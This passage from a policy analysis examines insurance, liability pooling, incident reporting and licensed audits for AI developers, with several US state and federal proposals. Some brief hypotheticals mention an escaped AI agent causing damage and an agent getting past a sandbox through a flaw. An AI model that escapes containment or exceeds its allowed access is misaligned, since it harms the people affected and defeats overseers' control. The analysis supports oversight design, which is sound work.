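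Requiring companies to buy a large amount of cover would also burden smaller firms most. At a price of 0.5% of the limit, $20 billion of cover costs $100 million a year. A developer with revenue of $600 million would spend a sixth of it on the premium, while Anthropic, at its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, would spend about 0.15%. Lower requirements for small firms would protect competition, but a thief can do as much harm with a small developer's model as with an equally capable one from a large developer. It would make more sense to base the requirement on the model's capabilities than on the company's revenue.

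### How a nuclear-style scheme would divide a loss

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 divides the American nuclear industry's liability into layers. Each operator carries private insurance, the whole industry contributes to a second layer after an accident, and the federal government is the backstop for both. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a similar scheme for AI. It cites the July 2026 report by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, which outlines a private layer of about $500 million and an industry pool in the low tens of billions.

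The table applies that sketch to three losses, using invented details. It assumes that the developer at fault bears the first $50 million and its insurer the next $450 million. Five developers then share up to $20 billion equally, and the government pays the rest.

| Total damage | Retention of the developer at fault | Its insurer | Pool of five developers | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $50 million | $250 million | None | None |
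| $8 billion | $50 million | $450 million | $7.5 billion | None |
| $60 billion | $50 million | $450 million | $20 billion | $39.5 billion |

In the $300 million case, the insurer pays most of the loss, so it has the usual reasons both to inspect and to be lenient. In the $8 billion case, each developer pays $1.5 billion through the pool. The four that did nothing wrong pay $6 billion between them, so they have a strong reason to want shared inspections and to expel a careless member. An expelled developer would then have to buy compulsory cover elsewhere or stop training large models.

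The government's guarantee would cover losses above $20.5 billion, so no company would gain from reducing the damage above that amount. For example, a security control that cut the damage from $60 billion to $30 billion would save $30 billion, all of it for the government. The government would therefore have to base the price of its guarantee on each company's security, or set security rules itself.

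The scheme could even weaken the incentives of the richest developers. If a court held a company with Anthropic's $131 billion liable for $60 billion, the company would pay $4.05 billion under the scheme, counting its share of the pool, instead of paying nearly all of the $60 billion itself. The law could reduce this effect by letting the pool and the government recover their money from a careless developer. A developer with $300 million in assets could not pay a $4 billion contribution after a disaster, so the pool would need to collect from such members in advance or demand collateral.

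CSIS argues that a backstop would cost nothing if a catastrophe never comes. That may be true of the government's budget, but a guarantee can change behaviour before it pays out. Trout lists "charity hazard", the expectation that the state will come to the rescue, among the reasons companies take too little care. But investors may already expect a rescue, in which case a formal scheme could at least charge for it. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues warn that America's 2002 terrorism backstop is in practice a subsidy and has created moral hazard, which is why CSIS prefers the nuclear model.

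The law would also have to define which events qualify for public money. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether a war exclusion applied to a claim of about $1.4 billion, and they settled only in January 2024. CSIS wants a statute to specify the kind of model failure that counts, the size of loss that triggers payment, and the official who certifies it. A theft of model weights would be hard to classify under any such definition. If a foreign agency copied a model and criminals used it against 400 companies over the next two years, lawyers could dispute whether that was one event or 400, whether it was an act of war, and whether the model had "failed" at all.

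*Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for some uses, and larger punitive damages to address catastrophic risks that nobody can insure. After a smaller accident, a court could use punitive damages to make a company pay for the disaster it risked. If an escaped agent did $10 million of damage but had a 1% chance of doing $50 billion, the court could add $500 million, which is 1% of the larger sum, while the company could still pay. The company would then have a strong reason to restrict its agents, but its insurer might not, because many jurisdictions limit insurance for punitive damages. The court would also have to estimate how likely the larger disaster had been.

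### Reviving the ordinary market

CSIS's other proposals mostly aim to help ordinary businesses buy cover. It reports that state commissioners have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses, and wants federal and state officials to agree on how broad such exclusions should be. W. R. Berkley's wording, for example, applies to any "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose its cover because of even a false accusation in a lawsuit. CSIS also wants a national map of what the exclusions leave uninsured, and a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI, excludes it or does not mention it.

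A deadline might cause some companies to lose cover they now have by accident, because insurers forced to decide whether to cover a risk may exclude it. CSIS accepts this, and expects customers who know about a gap to look for a policy that fills it. This seems likely for a chatbot's mistakes. It is less likely for stolen model weights, because the gap would most affect the thief's victims, who don't buy the policy.

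CSIS proposes starting with an AI incident database at NIST, the US standards agency. Companies would report routine incidents voluntarily and anonymously, as in the system NASA has run for American aviation since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send that system tens of thousands of reports a year, partly because reporting gives them some protection from enforcement. For severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure, a law would make reporting compulsory and keep the reports out of lawsuits.

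Schwarcz and Wolff agree that data is needed, although they doubt that insurance will make AI safer. According to CSIS, they want regulators to require companies to report incidents in a standard form, instead of waiting for insurers to collect the data.

CSIS argues that AI incidents are easier to share than cyber incidents, because a report that a model invented a medical code does not help an attacker. This does not hold for incidents inside an AI facility. A report that an agent got past a sandbox through a particular flaw, or that one administrator could copy the weights, would be as useful to a thief as any other security report. Because there are only a few leading developers, removing the company's name might not hide which one sent the report. Reports of incidents at AI facilities would need to be collected separately, with tighter restrictions on access. Insurers could perhaps see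 the totals and which controls failed, but not the technical details.

### Licensed auditors and government contracts

Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to regulate AI developers directly, with compulsory incident reporting and audits. An audit law doesn't depend on an insurer bearing the loss, so it can cover the theft of model weights even where no insurance policy does. But the government has to write a standard, find people able to check that companies meet it, and punish those that don't.

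The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft published in Congress in June 2026, would make some audits compulsory. According to CSIS, a centre at NIST would license independent verification organisations, and every developer of leading models with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one within a year and again every six months. The verifier would see unredacted materials, judge whether the company's safety framework was adequate, and report weaknesses in its controls. Fines would reach $1 million per violation per day, so a company that ignored the law for 40 days could owe $40 million, as much as the $40 million control costs in a year. The draft would also override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, which might end the Illinois audit before the federal one had been shown to work.

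Judging whether a framework is adequate is a much stronger test than checking whether a company follows it. A verifier could fail a company whose framework let one engineer copy a model, even if the engineer had followed the framework exactly. But without an agreed standard, two verifiers might reach opposite conclusions about the same company, and the company could hire the more favourable one.

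New York legislators made a similar proposal in October 2026. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that state-licensed examiners would assess developers' safety practices, and that a state office could limit the computing power a company uses for training if necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. The bill would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion on leading models over three years, which could include a rich start-up with no product or revenue. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, supports the bill. He said that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had limited access and only a few days.

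Other states reward companies that volunteer for verification. Connecticut will license up to five verifiers in a pilot from July 2027, and a company whose AI system passes can use the result as evidence if someone sues it. An Ohio bill would go much further by shielding a verified company from liability for the kind of harm the verifier had checked, unless the victim had clear and convincing evidence that the company had committed intentional misconduct, lied to the verifier or concealed information from it. This would make verification valuable to developers, but it would also reduce what they and their insurers stood to lose from a careless mistake, and leave victims to bear most of the losses if the verifier was wrong.

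California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills regulating AI auditors on 9 September, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). One sets criteria for recognising independent verification organisations. The other requires a public registry by 2029, after which only registered people may carry out audits that a company needs to comply with state law. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists California, Connecticut and Virginia as states with such a framework, though CSIS says that Virginia has so far only ordered a study.

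Gabriel Weil, a law professor, objects that developers who choose and pay their verifiers will shop for a lenient one, as companies did with credit rating agencies before 2008. CSIS replies that verifiers would need a public licence, and that the Connecticut and Ohio measures bar verifiers' staff from working for or owning shares in the companies they check. (Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, paid for the CSIS paper.) This only partly answers the objection, because the auditors in Gujarat also had licences, and became honest only when someone else chose them, paid them and repeated their measurements. None of the American measures described here assigns auditors by lot or pools their fees.

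Brundage and colleagues propose using the government's purchasing power instead of a general mandate. Public contracts would require suppliers of leading AI systems to undergo audits, with stricter requirements for uses such as health and defence. The contracts would also require explicit cover for AI risks, in either a special or a general policy. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to approve or reject insurers' pending requests for exclusions quickly, so that buyers know what insurers may exclude.

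A government purchasing rule that requires insurance or audits can take effect sooner than a new law, and a developer that finds the terms too strict can decline the contract. However, a company could keep its most dangerous research in a part of the business that sells nothing to the government. The contract's wording would matter a great deal, because a policy for chatbot errors could satisfy a requirement for "explicit AI cover". The government could instead require an audit of every system that stores the weights of the model it is buying. That audit would cover the facility itself, and the government could require it before any insurer covers theft of the weights.

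Some critics worry that private rules will displace public ones. CSIS acknowledges that insurers are not accountable to voters and need to consider only their own losses, but argues that the federal government was too slow to provide an alternative in cyber security. The state laws of 2025 and 2026 weaken this argument, since legislators have shown that they can act on AI within a year or two. Governments could also combine public and private rules. A regulator could set a minimum standard for protecting model weights from theft, which insurers have little reason to police, and leave outages and leaked records to insurers.

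### What developers and insurers have asked for

OpenAI has supported several audit laws. Da Costa reports in *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* that the company backed the Illinois bill, which industry groups opposed. Xinhua reports that when Newsom signed the California bills, OpenAI said it had supported both and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the California bills because it feared they would create a separate state regime while national and international standards were still developing.

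The industry has also encouraged the opposite policy. According to WilmerHale, leading AI executives met President Trump in late September 2026 and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight. A company can hold both positions if it regards self-regulation as second best, or if it mainly wants to avoid 50 different state regimes. National rules would also suit a large developer because its competitors would face the same delay.

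Sellers reported in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (30 November 2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model and that it, too, wanted mandatory checks on AI. He thought the company's position on liability might matter most to insurers. A check gives an insurer more information about a risk it already covers, whereas a new liability rule changes how much it has to pay. For a developer, an audit at the second of Brundage and colleagues' four levels costs $1 million or more, but strict liability for a catastrophe could bankrupt it.

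Insurers and brokers have asked mainly for better information. In a Lloyd's Market Association survey quoted by CSIS, insurers described themselves as "remote to insureds' use of AI". Aon, QBE and Generali contributed to the July 2026 report by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, which recommends a voluntary incident database and a requirement for insurers to state their position on AI. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, which earns money when companies buy insurance, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2025 that underwriting standards often act as "a form of guardrails". Verisk confirmed in July 2026 that it was considering new exclusions for AI agents.
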